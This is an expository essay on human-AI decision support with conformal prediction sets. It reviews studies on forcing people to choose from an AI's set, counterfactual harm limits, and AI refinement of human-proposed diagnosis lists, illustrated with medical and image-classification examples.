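The case for relying on models goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical with statistical prediction in 1954. Hullman and colleagues cite later reviews that also found human judgment tends to be less accurate than statistical models on average. They are not surprised by this when the person and the model use the same information, because fitting a model means finding an efficient way to use that information. Hullman and colleagues expect automation to make the best decisions if a person has nothing to add, though liability may still require a person to sign off.

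One could object to many of these comparisons that a real doctor would have asked questions and ordered tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians did both while working through simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

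These results weaken one common argument for keeping a doctor involved, which is that she knows things about the patient that the AI does not. Once the AI asks about a patient's history of tick bites or use of blood thinners, the doctor's advantage shrinks to what she can learn in ways the AI cannot.

Simulated cases leave out much of this remaining advantage. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is short of breath despite denying it, feel that his abdomen is rigid, remember that he looked healthier last month, or know that he is unlikely to take his medicine. In a simulation, such observations help only if someone has written them into the case, and then the AI can request them too.

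The less accurate side can also have something to add, even when the gap in accuracy is large. The emergency doctors deciding about bleeding patients were right less often than a simple score, yet they could tell apart patients whom the score treated as identical. A hospital could run the same test with an AI like MAI-DxO by pairing real patients to whom the AI gave the same risk and checking whether the hospital's doctors' decisions distinguish those who turn out to be ill.

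## Should people have to choose from the AI's set?

A doctor who sees a prediction set but may give any answer has to judge when to look outside it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, removed this judgment by requiring the person to pick an answer from the AI's set, so she can do well without knowing when to trust the AI. In a talk on this work, *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, Gomez Rodriguez describes the system as simplifying the person's problem instead of solving it. For an easy photograph the set might contain only "truck", and for a harder one "truck", "car" and "pickup".

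### Choosing the coverage

If the set does not contain the true answer, a person who must choose from it is certain to be wrong. Her accuracy is therefore

accuracy = coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the truth.

Higher coverage makes the sets longer, which usually makes the choice harder. Suppose that when the set contains the right answer, people choose it 82% of the time at 98% coverage, 94% of the time at 92% coverage, and 99% of the time at 80% coverage. Their overall accuracy is then 80%, 86% and 79%. The best of the three coverage levels is 92%, which a developer would be unlikely to pick in advance.

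Straitouri and colleagues search for this best value directly. With m past cases, there are only m different thresholds to compare. For each one, they estimate how often the person would be right and subtract a margin for estimation error. They then keep the threshold with the highest result. Marginal coverage, the main guarantee of conformal prediction for a model alone, is no longer guaranteed, because the developer has used the past cases to choose the coverage. The search treats coverage as a setting to adjust and doesn't need that guarantee. It would also work for any family of sets that a single parameter controls.

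The method uses records of people's unaided mistakes to predict how they would choose from each set, which avoids testing every set on people. Suppose people who see a truck answer "truck" 70% of the time, "car" 20% and "bus" 10%. If the set is {truck, bus}, the method assumes they keep the same ratio between the two remaining answers, so it predicts they will choose "truck" 70/80 = 87.5% of the time.

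The first tests used simulated people. On small photographs from ten categories, real people without help had been right 94.7% of the time, and the best of three models was right 96.4% of the time. Simulated people reached 99.0% with sets from that model, compared with 98.0% with the best lists of fixed length. On artificial tasks, a simulated person who was right 70% of the time alone reached 87% with a model that was also right 70% of the time. One who was right 90% of the time alone stayed at 90% with a model that was right only 30% of the time, because the search chooses longer sets when the model is poor.

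The reported gains are probably too large. In the main simulations, a person's mistakes depend on the true category but not on the particular photograph, so a truck that the model can't recognize is no harder for the person than any other truck. In practice, people and models often have trouble with the same blurry photographs.

### Strict and free choice compared

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the design on people. They used ImageNet16H, a collection that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as chair, oven, boat and bear, each at four levels of distortion. At the level they used, people without help were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

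The researchers computed every set that a conformal method could produce for each photograph, given this model and 120 past cases. They then collected 194,407 predictions from 2,751 participants, covering 19,200 different pairs of photograph and set, and released them as ImageNet16H-PS. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, the researchers encouraged them to choose from the set, but an "Other" option let them pick any remaining category. If a set was empty, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 categories.

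People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive level of coverage. The comparison is shown only in a graph, without exact figures. The graph's scale in Gomez Rodriguez's slides runs from 75.0% to 87.5%, so the difference is at most about 12 percentage points and may be far smaller.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting two kinds of cases in the lenient version. People rarely gave the right answer when it was outside the set, and more often gave a wrong answer when the right one was inside. But as the paper describes it, the second count includes people who picked a wrong answer from the set, which they could also have done in the strict version. That count therefore overstates how much people lost by leaving the set, and the difference in overall accuracy is better evidence.

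The experiment favored restriction because the model was more accurate than the participants and both saw the same photograph, so no participant had private information that would justify choosing "Other". The participants were also not experts, and the task was the same throughout. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with professionals such as doctors but note that these would be expensive, since even this study cost £7,150.

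The experiment also provided a way to tune the coverage without assuming a particular model of how people make mistakes. The algorithm tries a threshold, records whether the person is right, and infers what would have happened with other thresholds. It assumes that someone who picks the right answer from a set of five would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it, and that someone who misses it in a set of three would have missed it in any larger one. If a set doesn't contain the right answer, no smaller set does either.

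One answer can therefore determine the result for about half of the remaining thresholds. In the worst case, the accuracy lost while searching among m thresholds grows with √(log m) instead of √m. Ignoring constants, these factors are about 2 and 11 for 120 thresholds. People were more accurate with the threshold this method found than with the one from the earlier method, which relied on records of mistakes people made without help.

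*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives further support from a different kind of task, a wildfire-fighting game played by 1,600 people. An AI agent narrowed the actions available at each step, and another algorithm tuned how much choice the players kept. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. This shows complementarity even though the AI was far better than unaided people. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person usually makes results worse in such cases.

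### The best set for a person

Tuning the coverage changes the size of the sets, but the model still determines the order in which answers enter them, and that order can be wrong for the person. Suppose a model gives calibrated probabilities of 50% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis and 20% for ringworm. The doctor using it always recognizes ringworm, but she mistakes eczema for psoriasis half the time, and vice versa.

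| Set | Coverage | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| {eczema} | 50% | 50% |
| {eczema, psoriasis} | 80% | 40% |
| {eczema, ringworm} | 70% | 70% |
| {eczema, psoriasis, ringworm} | 100% | 60% |

The set of the two most likely diagnoses is the worst in the table because the doctor can't tell them apart. She is right in half of the 80% of cases that the set covers and wrong in all the ringworm cases. With {eczema, ringworm}, she never has to choose between the two diagnoses she confuses, so she is right whenever the set contains the correct one.

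Standard conformal prediction can't produce this set, because it adds diagnoses in order of probability. Its best set here is all three diagnoses, which leaves the doctor with the 60% accuracy she would have without AI. Someone who tuned only the coverage would conclude that the model didn't help the doctor, although a different set would raise her accuracy by 10 percentage points.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best set leaves out the most likely answer. Three possible answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The person never confuses the second and third answers with each other, but she often confuses each with the first. She is right 60% of the time when the set contains only the second and third answers, but only 49% of the time with the best conformal set, which contains all three.

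### Searching for better sets

Finding the best set can be very hard for a computer. De Toni and colleagues prove this by comparing it to the clique problem, the problem of determining whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members all know each other. In the proof, each member of the network stands for a possible answer, and the person never confuses two answers if the corresponding members know each other. A set of answers that she never confuses is then a group whose members all know each other, and the best set is the largest such group.

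The clique problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Approximation is hard too. With L possible answers, showing only the most likely one always achieves at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy. De Toni and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a substantially better fraction.

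These results concern the worst case and long lists of answers. With 16 categories there are only 65,535 non-empty sets, and a computer can simply check them all. For longer lists, De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead:

1. Rank the answers by the model's probability.
2. Take the k most likely answers and start with an empty set.
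3. Add the answer that gives the highest estimated accuracy for the person, and repeat until all k are in the set.
4. Do this for every k from 1 to L, and keep the best set found along the way.

For each k, the last set the algorithm evaluates contains the k most likely answers. It therefore evaluates every non-empty set that standard conformal prediction could produce, so the set it chooses is never worse than any of these by the algorithm's own estimate. The estimate multiplies the model's probability for each answer by the chance that the person would pick that answer from the set if it were correct, again based on the mistakes she makes without help. If her mistakes are described wrongly, the chosen set may be worse than a conformal one.

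De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated people whose mistakes matched those real people made on ImageNet16H. In the table, "best conformal sets" are the sets built with the best of four nonconformity scores, each at the coverage that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Distortion | People alone | Model alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
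| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Third | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy sets improved on the best conformal sets by at most 1.4 percentage points, and exhaustive search did no better. Most of the benefit came from restricting choice at all. Greedy sets had a larger advantage on artificial tasks where people made many mistakes. For example, with a model that was right 70% of the time, simulated people who were right 38% of the time alone reached 73% with conformal sets and 78% with greedy sets.

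On those artificial tasks, the greedy sets were longer on average. But for the categories examined, they were two to three times less likely to contain both the true answer and the answer people most often confused with it. This complicates the finding from free-choice experiments that people do better with shorter sets, since a longer set may be better if its answers are easier to tell apart.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the algorithm has an exact model of how the simulated person makes mistakes. The same assumption seems to inflate the benefit of conformal sets. At the third level of distortion, simulated people reached 91.9% with conformal sets, while the scale on the graph for real people at that level ends at 87.5%.

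### People who would have been right

In the skin example, the best set, {eczema, ringworm}, raises the doctor's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but some patients are worse off. Without the AI, she would correctly diagnose half of the patients with psoriasis, or 15 of every 100 patients. The set leaves out psoriasis, so she gets all 15 wrong when she has to choose from it. Her accuracy still improves because she correctly diagnoses 25 more patients with eczema.

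Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure this loss as the average counterfactual harm,

H = P(right alone and wrong with the set).

The definition is about the person's final answer, but we can also ask whether an AI removes the correct answer from a set of answers the person proposed.

The change in accuracy equals the share of cases in which the system helps minus the share in which it harms. A trial can measure this difference but not the two shares. Suppose people are right 76% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the system. The system may have helped in 4% of cases and harmed in none, or it could have helped in 24% and harmed in 20%, if everyone who was wrong with the system would have been right alone. A trial of any size would give the same figures in both cases.

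To learn which is true, we would have to see the same person judge the same case with and without the system, everything else unchanged. Asking her twice doesn't achieve this, because she may remember the case or think about it differently the second time.

Some harm is still certain, because a person who would have been right alone must be wrong when she has to choose from a set that leaves out the right answer. Harm is harder to determine when the set includes the right answer. A person who would have correctly answered "psoriasis" alone might choose "eczema" when the screen offers only those two, perhaps because the short list makes her reconsider.

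Straitouri and colleagues rule this out with an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. It holds that if a person picks the right answer from a set, she would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. The tuning algorithm described above relies on the same assumption. All harm then comes from sets that miss the truth, so

H = P(right alone and truth outside the set).

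A hospital could calculate this from its doctors' past unaided diagnoses before anyone used the system. It would compute the AI's set for each past patient and count how many of the doctors' correct diagnoses it would have excluded.

But no experiment can confirm the assumption, since it concerns what one person would have done in a situation that never occurred. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, under which the share of people who answer a given case correctly does not fall when the set gets smaller but still contains the truth. Some individuals may do worse with the smaller set as long as at least as many do better. Researchers can test this by showing different people sets of different sizes. In ImageNet16H-PS, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on photographs so easy that almost everyone was right.

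The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the figure from the formula above. The upper end adds the share of cases in which the person was wrong alone and the set contains the truth. The set cannot spoil answers that were already wrong, but the share of such answers limits how many others it can spoil. Among people who see a set containing the truth, the share harmed cannot exceed the share who are wrong with the set, which by assumption is no larger than the share who were wrong alone.

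Suppose people working alone are wrong in 24% of cases. Suppose also that in 5% of all cases they would be right alone but the set excludes the correct answer, and that in 19% of all cases they would be wrong alone but the set contains it. The harm is then somewhere between 5% and 24%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide. For example, a set that lists every possible answer can't harm anyone, because it rules nothing out, yet the upper limit is still the entire error rate of 24%. The assumption that an experiment can test therefore gives only a loose estimate of the harm, and a precise figure requires another assumption that no experiment can test.

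### Keeping harm below a limit

Given the stronger assumption, a developer can use conformal risk control to choose sets that keep average harm below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and others developed this method as an extension of conformal prediction, which controls how often the set excludes the correct answer. Conformal risk control can also limit the average of other losses, provided that the loss never increases when the sets grow. Here, the loss is 1 if the person answered correctly without the set and the set excludes her answer, and 0 otherwise.

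The developer needs n past cases with the true answer and the person's unaided answer. For each possible threshold, she counts the past cases that the sets would have harmed, k, and accepts the threshold if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the harm limit.

The 1 added to the numerator counts the new case as harmed by its set, the worst possible outcome. If past and new cases are exchangeable, the new case is no more likely to be harmed than any other, so the limit holds on average. With a limit of 1%, the sets may harm at most nine of 999 past cases, or none if there are only 99. If the loss were 1 whenever the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, this rule would give the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction.

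Under the weaker assumption, the developer has to control both parts of the upper limit. Longer sets exclude fewer correct answers, but they also contain the correct answer in more of the cases that people got wrong on their own. She therefore divides the harm limit between the two parts and looks for thresholds that satisfy both. Since the second part can be large even for harmless sets, she may not find any.

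Straitouri and colleagues tested the method under the stronger assumption on two datasets. For ImageNet16H, which has 32,431 unaided predictions from 145 people, they simulated choices from sets and used five models whose accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6% on the photographs with the third level of distortion. ImageNet16H-PS has the choices that people really made from sets. In both, every threshold that restricted people's choice caused some harm. With a limit of 1%, the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy were not acceptable.

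The method usually kept harm below the limit, but it also rejected many thresholds that would have done so. The researchers used only a tenth of the photographs to choose the thresholds, and the method rejected fewer when they used more. If only the weaker assumption holds, the true harm may be higher than the experiments suggest, because the experiments' figures for harm are then the lower end of the range.

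The trade-off appeared with these models and photographs, but it may not hold everywhere. Sets would harm nobody if they excluded the correct answer only in cases that people would have got wrong anyway. Straitouri and colleagues suspect that building sets to account for the mistakes people and models share could reduce harm.

Like marginal coverage, average harm can differ greatly between groups of patients. The definition also counts every wrong answer equally, so excluding a melanoma counts the same as excluding a mole.

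### Should professionals lose the last word?

If all errors are equally bad, harm does not seem to need its own limit. The total number of errors already includes the people the system harms, and a system that helps 12% of patients and harms 2% leads to fewer wrong diagnoses than one that helps 5% and harms none. Straitouri and colleagues appeal to the medical principle of first doing no harm. Someone who holds this principle would consider it worse for the system to spoil a correct diagnosis than to fail to prevent a wrong one.

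The AI's suggestions can also make people less accurate when they are free to ignore them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a list of ten suggestions had this effect on some photographs. When people must choose from the set, a developer can at least count in advance how many correct answers the sets would exclude, and adjust the coverage to limit that number. With free choice, the harm depends on how each person reacts to the suggestions, which is harder to predict.

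Supporters of restriction also point out that professionals already work with such limits. Straitouri and colleagues compare their design to the automated systems that keep pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a system that blocks a dangerous maneuver only has to detect the danger, whereas a prediction set rules out every diagnosis it doesn't contain.

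Evidence from medicine is limited. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions helped doctors and nurses improve their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. The study compared working with and without the tool, so it isn't evidence that forcing them to choose from its suggestions would have helped more.

Requiring people to choose from the AI's set could do harm, mainly because they may have information that the model lacks. In the earlier example of 100 emergency patients, the doctor would catch 18 infections by treating everyone with a stiff neck, which the model cannot see. If the screen allows only "no infection", all 18 go without treatment. Tuning the coverage to her results on patients like these would reveal the problem and lead to longer sets. But if such patients are a small part of a large population in which short sets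 work well, the coverage that gives the best results overall may still exclude infection from their sets.

The sets can also be tuned for the wrong goal. Hullman and colleagues object that a count of correct diagnoses ignores how much harm each error does. Sets that maximize this count may contain only psoriasis even when a less likely melanoma would be far worse to miss. A developer could use a measure that gives more weight to missed cancers, but Straitouri and colleagues left other measures to future work, and the system's users would have to agree on the weights.

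Restriction also changes who is responsible for a mistake. If the set excludes Lyme disease, the doctor can't diagnose it however carefully she examines the patient, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing it. The responsibility belongs largely to those who chose the model, the coverage and the harm limit. They may be able to justify their choice by showing that fewer patients get a wrong diagnosis overall. But they never saw this patient, and the doctor who did may have to sign a diagnosis she believes is wrong.

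For this reason, an emergency exit seems necessary. According to a footnote in the original paper, experts may need to be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. The doctor would then have to judge when not to trust the AI, which forced choice was supposed to make unnecessary. A hospital could make the exit harder to use than the "Other" button in the experiment, for example by requiring a written reason or a colleague's agreement. This might discourage careless exits, but it might also lead a doctor in a hurry to accept a set she knows is wrong.

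## Can an AI refine a person's own set without making it worse?

A doctor who must choose from the AI's set cannot pick any diagnosis that the model rates as unlikely, even if she has good reason to suspect it. In one alternative, she first lists the diagnoses she considers plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others. Her list is the human-proposed set, written H.

Marginal coverage is the wrong target for the final set because it doesn't show whether the AI removed correct answers the person had already included. Suppose a doctor's lists contain the right diagnosis for 80 of every 100 patients, and the final sets contain it for 90. The AI may have kept all 80 correct diagnoses and added 10 of the 20 she had missed. It may also have added all 20 but removed 10 of the 80 she had listed. Both systems have 90% marginal coverage, but a doctor is unlikely to consider them equally good.

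### Limits on removal and recovery

Noorani and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025 and at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replace the single guarantee with two. If C(X) is the final set, they require

P(Y ∉ C(X) | Y ∈ H(X)) ≤ ε and P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∉ H(X)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first probability, the removal rate, is how often the final set drops the truth when the person had listed it. The second, the recovery rate, is how often the final set contains the truth when the person had missed it. With ε = 5% and 1 − δ = 70%, the AI may drop the right diagnosis for at most 5% of patients whose doctor listed it, and must add it for at least 70% of the others.

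A set of all possible answers would meet both requirements, so Noorani and colleagues look for the sets that meet them and have the smallest average size.

They call the first requirement "counterfactual harm" and the second "complementarity". These terms usually refer to final answers, but here they concern only the sets.

### One threshold for pruning and one for adding

Suppose that the true probability p(y | x) of each answer is known, where x is what the model sees, and that the person's list also depends only on x. Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets then have a simple form. The final set includes an answer y if

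- 1 − p(y | x) ≤ b and the person listed y, or
- 1 − p(y | x) ≤ a and the person did not list y.

The threshold b controls pruning and the threshold a controls additions. Both are the same for every case.

The proof weighs the length of the set against the chance that it contains the truth. Including an answer y makes the set longer by one and raises that chance by p(y | x). This gain helps keep the removal rate down if the person listed the answer, and helps raise the recovery rate if she did not. We multiply the gain by a weight, λ₁ for listed answers and λ₂ for unlisted ones, and an answer is worth including if the result is at least 1. A listed answer therefore needs a probability of at least 1/λ₁, and an unlisted one needs at least 1/λ₂. A stricter requirement on either rate means a larger weight, so less likely answers get in.

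Only the pruning threshold matters if the person lists every possible answer, and only the threshold for additions matters if she lists none. In both cases, the theorem reduces to an older result for a model alone. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proved that a single threshold on the true probabilities gives the smallest average set for a given marginal coverage. With the limits above, coverage would be 95% for a doctor who always listed everything and 70% for one who never listed anything.

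### A photograph and 498 past patients

In practice, the true probabilities are unknown, so Noorani and colleagues use the model's estimates and set the thresholds from past cases. For each past case, they need the model's probabilities, the person's list and the true answer. The offline version of their method, which sets the thresholds once, has four steps:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true answer in each past case, for instance one minus the model's probability.
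2. Separate the cases in which the person listed the true answer from those in which she did not.
3. Sort the n₁ scores in the first group and take the one with rank (n₁ + 1)(1 − ε), rounding up. This is the threshold for listed answers.
4. Sort the n₂ scores in the second group and take the one with rank (n₂ + 1)(1 − δ), rounding up. This is the threshold for unlisted answers.

Suppose a clinic has records of 498 past patients, and the doctor listed the right diagnosis for 399 and missed it for 99. With a removal limit of 5%, the first threshold is the 380th smallest of the 399 scores, say 0.93. With a recovery target of 70%, the second is the 70th smallest of the 99 scores, say 0.60.

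The doctor now sees the skin photograph from the start. She lists an ordinary mole and basal cell carcinoma as possible diagnoses. The model gives melanoma a 46% probability.

| Diagnosis | Score | On her list? | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.54 | no | 0.60 | added |
| Mole | 0.73 | yes | 0.93 | kept |
| Benign keratosis | 0.84 | no | 0.60 | left out |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.94 | yes | 0.93 | removed |
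| Three others | at least 0.95 | no | 0.60 | left out |

The final set contains melanoma and mole. The AI would have kept benign keratosis if the doctor had listed it, because a listed diagnosis needs a probability of only 7%, while an unlisted one needs 40%.

The clinic can't know whether the new patient belongs with the 399 or the 99, so the method compares each diagnosis with the threshold that would apply if that diagnosis were correct. The rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction then works within each group. If past and new cases are exchangeable, the final set keeps the correct diagnosis with probability at least 1 − ε when it was on the list, and adds it with probability at least 1 − δ when it was missing. When no scores tie, these probabilities exceed their targets by less than 1/(n₁ + 1) and 1/(n₂ + 1), here 0.25 and 1 percentage points.

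This is conformal calibration in two categories. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general method, Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides all case-answer pairs into groups and guarantees coverage in each group. Noorani and colleagues contribute the choice of groups and the theorem about the smallest sets.

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds however poor the model is. It also holds however the doctor makes her lists.

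The recovery threshold depends on the cases the doctor got wrong, and a good doctor has few of these. With 99 such cases, the clinic's long-run recovery rate has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points around its 70% target. With only 20 cases, the standard deviation would be about 10 points.

### Four lost, fourteen gained

The truth is either on the person's list or not, so the coverage of the final sets follows directly from the two rates. If both exactly meet their targets, then

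coverage = P(Y ∈ H)(1 − ε) + P(Y ∉ H)(1 − δ).

Noorani and colleagues tested their method on the distorted photographs of ImageNet16H. At the highest level of distortion, the human-proposed sets had two labels each and 80.1% coverage. The AI's changes raised coverage to 90.2% and cut the average size to 1.49 labels. The removal limit was 5%, and the paper gives δ as 0.70.

The value δ = 0.70 can't be right as written. The AI would then have to recover only 30% of the missing labels, and the formula would give 0.801 × 0.95 + 0.199 × 0.30 = 82.1%. If 0.70 is instead the recovery target, 1 − δ, the formula gives 0.801 × 0.95 + 0.199 × 0.70 = 90.0%, very close to the reported coverage. The same reading fits the other three image results to within 0.2 percentage points.

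The formula also splits the 10-point gain into two parts. In about 4 of every 100 photographs, the AI removed a correct label that people had proposed, and in about 14 it added one they had missed. The sets still became shorter because the AI reduced the average number of wrong labels per set from 1.20 to 0.59.

### Results on photographs and diagnoses

Each cell in the table gives coverage and average set size. Noorani and colleagues compared the final sets with standard conformal sets from the AI alone. They tuned the AI-alone sets to have about the same coverage, so the fair comparison is between the sizes.

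| Task and size of the proposed set | Proposed set | After the AI's changes | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, highest distortion, 1 label | 72.5% / 1.00 | 88.2% / 1.36 | 88.3% / 1.48 |
| Photographs, highest distortion, 2 labels | 80.1% / 2.00 | 90.2% / 1.49 | 90.7% / 1.65 |
| Photographs, second-lowest distortion, 1 label | 92.6% / 1.00 | 97.6% / 1.43 | 97.6% / 2.27 |
| Photographs, second-lowest distortion, 2 labels | 96.1% / 2.00 | 98.3% / 1.77 | 98.3% / 2.10 |
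| Diagnoses with GPT-4o, 1 disease | 71% / 1.00 | 90% / 2.84 | 88% / 4.64 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-4o, up to 2 diseases | 87% / 1.95 | 93% / 3.14 | 90% / 9.12 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-5, 1 disease | 71% / 1.00 | 91% / 1.59 | 91% / 1.76 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-5, up to 2 diseases | 87% / 1.95 | 93% / 1.65 | 93% / 1.95 |

In every row, the final sets were smaller than the AI's own sets and had higher coverage than the proposed sets. They were smaller than the proposed sets in three rows, all of which started from two answers, and larger in the other five.

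Some of the differences are uncertain. For the less distorted photographs with two proposed labels, the average set size was 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across ten random splits of the data. That standard deviation is larger than the advantage over the AI alone. People's two most common labels excluded the correct one for at most about 46 of the 1,200 photographs at this distortion level, so the recovery threshold depended on very few cases. The researchers also selected the limits for each row. An appendix shows the same advantage over the AI alone in further settings for the diagnosis task.

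The diagnosis task used records from *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of about 1.3 million artificial patients with complaints such as a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. Each patient has one of 49 diseases, a set of symptoms, a medical history and a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark built partly on these records, points out that the diseases on such a list are alternatives, not conditions the patient has at the same time.

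GPT-5 was a strong model when the paper appeared, and GPT-4o was older and weaker. The appendix attributes the same GPT-5 figures to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, so it is unclear which model produced them. Refining with GPT-4o raised coverage but made the lists much longer than the originals. GPT-4o alone still did far worse than the refined lists. In one setting, its lists averaged 22.4 of the 49 diseases at 93% coverage, while the refined lists averaged 3.7 at 94%.

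### Intervals for crime rates

The third task was to predict the violent crime rate in American communities. A person proposed a range of numbers, and the AI used one band of plausible values to trim that range and another to add values outside it. Two neural networks estimated these bands, and past cases determined how much to widen or narrow them.

For a less accurate simulated person, the proposed ranges had 76.0% coverage and an average length of 0.581. The final ranges had 86.2% coverage and an average length of 0.380, slightly shorter than the 0.394 for the AI alone. For a more accurate simulated person, coverage rose from 87.2% to 94.8% and average length fell from 0.618 to 0.528, compared with 0.608 for the AI alone.

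Noorani and colleagues conclude that better human proposals lead to larger gains over the AI alone, but the evidence is thin. When the recovery target was slightly higher, the AI's own ranges were shorter (0.588) despite higher coverage (95.3%). Higher coverage should come with longer ranges, so the AI baseline varied by at least 0.02 for some other reason. The final ranges in that setting were only 0.03 shorter than the AI's.

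### Where the "human" sets came from

No individual person wrote down a set of plausible answers in any of these experiments.

For the photographs, the researchers pooled several people's labels and took the one or two most common. A crowd is usually more accurate than its individual members. At the highest distortion, the most common label was right 72.5% of the time, while individuals were right 60.3% of the time in the data that De Toni and colleagues used. One person's list of two labels might therefore be a much weaker starting point than the crowd's.

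For the diagnoses, the "doctor" was a rule-based computer program, and its list was the top one or two diseases in its differential diagnosis. Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave the program all of a patient's symptoms and history at once. It used the same medical knowledge base they had used to generate the patients, and they discarded any patient whose true disease was missing from its differential diagnosis. These steps make sense for building a dataset, but they make the program better at diagnosing these patients than it would be at diagnosing real ones.

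For the crime rates, the researchers took the true rate, added random noise, and put a range of random width around the result.

The guarantees do not depend on how the sets arose, so they would also hold for real doctors' lists if past and new cases were exchangeable, but the sizes of the gains might differ. A doctor might list fewer diseases when busy, or leave out the obvious one because she expects the AI to add it. Such changes break exchangeability, and Noorani and colleagues have an online version of the method that updates the thresholds after each case.

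### When does the person's list add anything?

Suppose again that the true probabilities are known and that the list depends only on what the model sees. The theorem then gives the smallest sets that satisfy both requirements. But a rule that ignores the list and uses one threshold gives sets that are at least as small at the same coverage.

This follows from the result by Sadinle and colleagues, which covers every rule for turning x into a set. If the list depends only on x, so does the final set, which makes using two thresholds one such rule. The thresholds from the photograph show where the loss comes from. With them, the AI keeps a listed diagnosis with a probability of 8% and leaves out an unlisted one with a probability of 30%. If those probabilities are correct and the list contains no further information, swapping the two diagnoses keeps the set the same size and raises its chance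 of containing the truth by 22 percentage points.

Any gain over the AI alone must therefore come from errors in the model's probabilities or from the person's private information. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same point about single predictions in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. A person can beat a predictor that makes ideal use of its information only if she has information it lacks.

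In the photograph task, people and the model saw the same pictures, so the gains probably came from people making up for the model's errors. The model was VGG19, an older image classifier, and people apparently recognized some objects that it did not.

Model error also seems to explain the gains on the diagnoses. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two small systems on the artificial patients, which named the true disease 97% and 99% of the time after asking about symptoms. The records therefore contain nearly all the information needed, and a language model that does worse is using them badly. However, the researchers raised the rates of very rare diseases to at least 10% so that enough patients would have them. A model that relied on real-life disease rates would be wrong about these patients even if its medical knowledge were good.

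If this explanation is correct, the list should help less as the model improves, and it did. Starting from one proposed disease, the final sets were 39% smaller than the AI's own with GPT-4o but only 10% smaller with GPT-5. Starting from up to two, they were 66% smaller with GPT-4o and 15% smaller with GPT-5. Models have improved a lot since then, so the advantage on records like these may now be even smaller.

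The simulated person had private information only in the crime task, since the proposed ranges there were built around the true answer. Private information is also the clearest reason to ask a person at all, because a better model cannot replace what she knows.

### Private information changes the best score

The theorem assumes that the list depends only on x, so it does not cover a person with private information, such as the doctor in the earlier example of 100 emergency patients. The model gives every patient a 30% risk of infection. The doctor lists only "infection" for the 20 patients with a stiff neck and only "no infection" for the other 80. Her one-answer lists contain the truth for 86 patients. To match this coverage, the model alone would have to list both answers for about half of the patients, chosen at random.

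Now suppose the AI should recover 80% of the 14 cases that the doctor misses, while removing no more than 5% of her correct answers. Twelve of the missed cases are infections without a stiff neck, and two are patients with a stiff neck but no infection. The best solution is to add "infection" to the lists of the 80 patients, which recovers 12 of the 14 cases with an average of 1.8 answers per patient.

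A threshold on the model's probabilities can't do this. The model gives "no infection" a higher probability than "infection" for every patient, so any threshold low enough to add a missing "infection" also adds a missing "no infection". Every patient's list then contains both answers, which makes it useless.

The AI can fix this by scoring each answer by its probability given both x and the person's list. When the doctor lists only "no infection", 15% of patients have an infection, and when she lists only "infection", 10% do not. With these probabilities, the AI adds the answers in the right order. A developer would have to learn these probabilities from past lists, using different cases from those used to set the thresholds.

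Estimating such probabilities is difficult. One common method multiplies the model's probability for each answer by how often the person gives her actual response when that answer is true. This assumes that, once we know the truth, the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined probabilities can be miscalibrated even when the person's judgment was calibrated, and that the miscalibration grows as a model that shares the person's information approaches the ideal predictor. Miscalibration would be less serious here than usual because past cases still set the two thresholds, so bad probabilities would make the sets longer without breaking the limits on removal and recovery.

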